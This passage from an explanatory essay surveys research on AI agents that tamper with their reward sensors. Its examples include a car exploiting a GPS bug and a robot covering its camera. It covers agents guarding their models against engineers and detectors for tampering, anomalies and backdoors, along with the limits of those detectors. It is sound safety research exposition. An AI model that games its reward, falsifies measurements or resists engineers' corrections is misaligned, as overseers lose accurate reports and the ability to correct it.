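In the last row, the designers have given the car a goal about the world, but the car still uses the bug. Its model has only one explanation for the new reading, that the car has moved. With a sensor-health variable, the model can also explain the reading as a sensor fault, so here the variable prevents the mistake that the objection expects it to cause.

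The utility must also refer to the right part of the agent's model. Designers write the goal before the agent has learned its model, so they can only describe what they mean and rely on the agent to find a match. Hibbard acknowledges that the description may match nothing, but it may also match the wrong thing. If designers define "arrived" by examples of trips on which the GPS worked, "the car is there" and "the GPS shows that it is there" fit every example equally well. Examples in which the two differ would help, such as the recordings from Jammertest, where the true position is known.

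*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* answers the worry about inaccurate models by pointing out that they cause simpler disasters anyway, as when someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while drying his hair. That is true, but a planner searches for the action with the highest predicted utility, so it tends to find the errors in its model that make an action look better than it is, rather than encountering errors at random.

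### Two paths to the same reward

Everitt and colleagues analyse the problem with causal influence diagrams. Squares in these diagrams stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for its rewards and circles for everything else, and solid arrows show what can influence what. An agent can have a reason to influence something for the sake of reward only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from a decision to a reward. The car has two such paths:

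driving → position → GPS reading → reward

using the bug → condition of the receiver → GPS reading → reward

The second path bypasses the car's position. An agent can have this motive for tampering only if its diagram contains such a path, and even then, whether tampering benefits the agent depends on the numerical values in the model.

An agent usually needs accurate readings to plan, which gives it some reason to leave its sensors alone. That reason is weaker when the reward comes from a different sensor than the one the agent navigates by, because the agent can falsify the reward sensor and still navigate accurately. It is also weak for the car with the GPS bug, since a parked car doesn't need to navigate.

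One remedy is to base the reward on the whole history of actions and observations instead of the latest reading. The car would then earn nothing for a GPS position it reached without driving. In principle, such a reward exists whenever some fixed way of acting reliably completes the task, because the designers can reward exactly that behaviour. But if they already know the behaviour, they could program it directly. A useful reward has to apply however the agent completes the task, which is much harder to design.

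The other remedy, which follows Hibbard, is to calculate the reward from the agent's beliefs. Everitt and colleagues illustrate it with a robot that is meant to push diamonds into a goal area but can also stick pictures of diamonds on its camera lens. If the reward counts the diamonds in view, the best plan is to cover the lens with pictures and walk to the goal area. To predict its future observations well, the robot has to keep track of the real diamonds, because the pictures can come off. A reward based on those beliefs can therefore favour moving real diamonds.

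The reward program has to interpret the beliefs correctly, though. A network might represent 90% confidence that the car has arrived as (0.9, 0.1). If a retrained version represented it as (0.1, 0.9), the reward would be reversed. An agent that foresees such changes may have a reason to protect its current model, even from engineers who want to improve it. Everitt and colleagues suggest that the agent plan as if its current model will make all its later decisions. It then has no reason to alter or protect the model, provided the reward program stays fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

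An agent might also alter its reward program instead of the readings. The suggested defence is to have the agent judge every future by its current reward program, so that it would gain nothing by switching to one that gives higher rewards. Hibbard similarly proves, under certain assumptions, that an agent will not replace its utility function, because it judges the replacement by the current one.

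These design principles aren't backed by experiments, and none of them explains how to specify a good reward. Everitt and colleagues prefer them to isolating or encrypting the reward process because they expect a sufficiently capable agent to get around most defences. Authenticated satellite signals wouldn't stop the car either, because the bug is in its receiver.

### Telling real success from falsified readings

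If a design can't remove the reason to tamper, a monitor might still detect the tampering. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) presents four text datasets to test this. Each case has several measurements of whether a desired outcome occurred. Every measurement is positive in both real and false successes, but the outcome occurred only in the real ones.

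The researchers divided each collection into trusted cases, in which the measurements always match the truth, and untrusted cases, in which they may not. A detector could learn from the measurements in both groups but not from the true outcomes of the untrusted cases. This setup imitates a situation in which people understand an AI system's simple actions but not its complicated ones.

| Collection | Desired outcome | Measurements |
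|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | A short program leaves a diamond object in a list | Shine, hardness and printed description of the contents |
| Generated stories | An AI in a story really earns its profit target | Bank's website, a call to the bank and a review of transactions |
| Text properties | A text meets a certain condition | Three features of an edited version of the text |
| Function correctness | A program does what its description requires | The results of its tests |

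In one false success from the vault collection, the program replaces the diamond with a rock of the same hardness and falsifies the other two measurements. In the stories, GPT-4 predicted both what an auditor would find and whether the money was really there.

The researchers first trained a language model to predict the measurements from the text. They reasoned that a model that does this well may have to work out what really happened, so its internal activity may contain the answer. They then trained probes, like those in the film test, on that activity.

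The probe that did best on the stories was trained to distinguish trusted cases from cases in which the measurements disagreed. Such disagreement suggests that someone tampered with some measurements and missed others. The researchers then applied the probe to cases in which every measurement was positive, where an ordinary consistency check would find nothing wrong. They trained another probe to distinguish trusted positive cases from untrusted ones, hoping that false successes would look stranger than real ones.

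A detector's score is the probability that it rates a random real success above a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5. On the vault collection, these two probes scored 0.93 and 0.91. The researchers also showed they could set an alarm threshold without knowing the true outcomes. They aimed to let through 5% of false successes, and the probes let through 3.8% and 3.5%. These figures don't show how many real successes the probes would have rejected.

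Results on the other collections were weaker. The best probe for the stories was far from perfect, although a classifier trained on the true outcomes was nearly perfect, so the information was available. Some simple methods scored below 0.5 on the stories because they had learned the wrong distinction from the trusted cases. The two probes beat the simple methods on text properties, but no method did on function correctness.

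A likely reason is that measurements in the last two collections can conflict without any tampering. A program that passes four tests and fails a fifth is probably just wrong, whereas if one camera shows a diamond and another shows an empty vault, something has interfered with a camera. The method therefore needs sensors that rarely conflict unless something is wrong with them.

Roger and colleagues wrote or generated the falsified cases themselves, and no model was trying to avoid detection. The models were also small, even for 2023. If an agent successfully protects its sensors from an outside attacker, the case may also contain the same signs of attempted tampering as one in which the sensors gave false readings. A detector that can't separate the two could penalise the agent for defending itself.

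Tampering can matter even when it isn't deliberate. NIST (2025) makes this point about tests of AI models, where a solution that exploits a loophole can make a test measure the wrong thing whatever the model's intent.

### Looking for an unusual cause

Much of the later work tries to detect unusual causes of good readings, rather than tampering specifically. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes the strategy. ("ELK" stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", or getting a model to report what it knows.) Researchers first use cases without tampering to find the normal reason why a model predicts good readings. They then test whether the same reason explains its prediction in a new case.

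The research group EleutherAI tested anomaly detectors on language models that it had trained to behave differently in certain contexts. According to *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, the detectors separated normal from unusual behaviour well on some tasks. But EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that methods based on how the network produced its answer did not consistently beat simpler ones that used only its internal activity. *MAD research update 2* found that detection on tasks other than arithmetic was much worse on Llama 3.1 8B than on Mistral 7B, although the researchers had trained both the same way. The two kinds of context were less distinct in Llama's internal activity. A detector that works on one model may therefore fail on its replacement.

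*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports better results by testing how well trusted examples account for a model's behaviour on a new input. Its detector scored at least 0.98 on language models with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants and a particular trigger sets off. It also worked when the attacker had disguised the model's internal activity. But the paper tests mainly backdoors, which may be easier to recognise than tampering that an agent discovers for itself.

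Another approach looks for effects in the world instead of inside the network. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) distinguishes an error in a reading from a real change by checking whether other readings change too. If the car has really arrived, its cameras show a different street and its wheel sensors have recorded the trip, whereas an error in the GPS reading alone does not affect those sensors.

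The paper's model assumes that readings have no effects, which is often false for a machine that acts on them. For example, a frozen camera image can make a robot arm overshoot, and the sensors in its joints then record a real movement caused by the false reading. The test is therefore most reliable before the agent has acted on the reading.

### Can two causes of the same reading be told apart?

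All these detectors assume that tampering differs from real success in a way that a computer can find in a reasonable time. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* examines whether this is always true, and explains the difficulty with a test for prime numbers. The Fermat test checks a number n by picking a random smaller number a and calculating the remainder when aⁿ is divided by n. If the remainder is a, n passes. Every prime passes, and most other numbers soon fail, but a few, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every choice of a. The smallest is 561 (3 × 11 × 17).

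Primes and Carmichael numbers both pass the Fermat test, but for different reasons. In the analogy, a prime is a real success, a Carmichael number is a case of tampering, and a pass is a good sensor reading. An AI system might similarly predict readings perfectly without containing anything that distinguishes real success from tampering.

If a task is hard and tampering with sensors is easy, a planner that searches for good readings will mostly find plans that tamper, even if tampering almost never happens by accident. The same thing can happen in a search for primes that uses the Fermat primality test, which some composites, called Carmichael numbers, also pass. Suppose 1,000 primes pass for every Carmichael number, but the search also requires a property shared by half the Carmichael numbers and only one prime in a million. Among the results, Carmichael numbers will outnumber primes by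 500 to 1.

Better tests separate primes from Carmichael numbers, but mathematicians used the Fermat test long before they had one, and there is no obvious way to derive a better test from it automatically. The author knew of no clear case in which two distinct causes were impossible to tell apart efficiently, but saw only about a 20% chance that some general principle guarantees distinct causes can be told apart and is strong enough to rule out sensor tampering.

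If good sensor readings caused by success can't be distinguished from those caused by tampering, training a model to report tampering honestly won't help, because it has no efficient way to find the answer. Inspecting its internal activity won't help either. ARC suggests making the sensors so redundant and well protected that tampering with them is harder than doing the task. That seems realistic for a delivery robot but much less so for a system more capable than the people who protect the sensors. A weaker version would make accidental tampering practically impossible and then look for signs that the agent is planning to tamper deliberately.

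### Would ignorance be safer?

Designers could respond to the objection by keeping an agent ignorant of how its sensors work, which would make deliberate tampering harder to plan. But an agent can also find a shortcut by trial and error. Everitt and colleagues recall experiments in which rats could press a button to stimulate the pleasure centre in their brains. The rats did not understand how the electrodes worked, yet they pressed the button so persistently that they neglected to eat and sleep. A car rewarded for its GPS reading could discover the bug in the same way.

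Knowledge of the sensor is dangerous when an agent's goal is to get a particular reading, because it helps the agent find the easiest way to produce that reading. The same knowledge is protective when the goal concerns the world, as when a car's goal is to reach a destination. A false position reading makes the car less likely to arrive, so it has a reason to keep its receiver accurate and to discount the reading if the receiver fails.

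Engineers may not know which goal a trained agent has learned, since both goals lead to the same behaviour while the sensors work. Until they can tell, it is safer to deny the agent access to the receiver's software and the reward program, and to test it in a simulator where a false reading and real success earn different scores.
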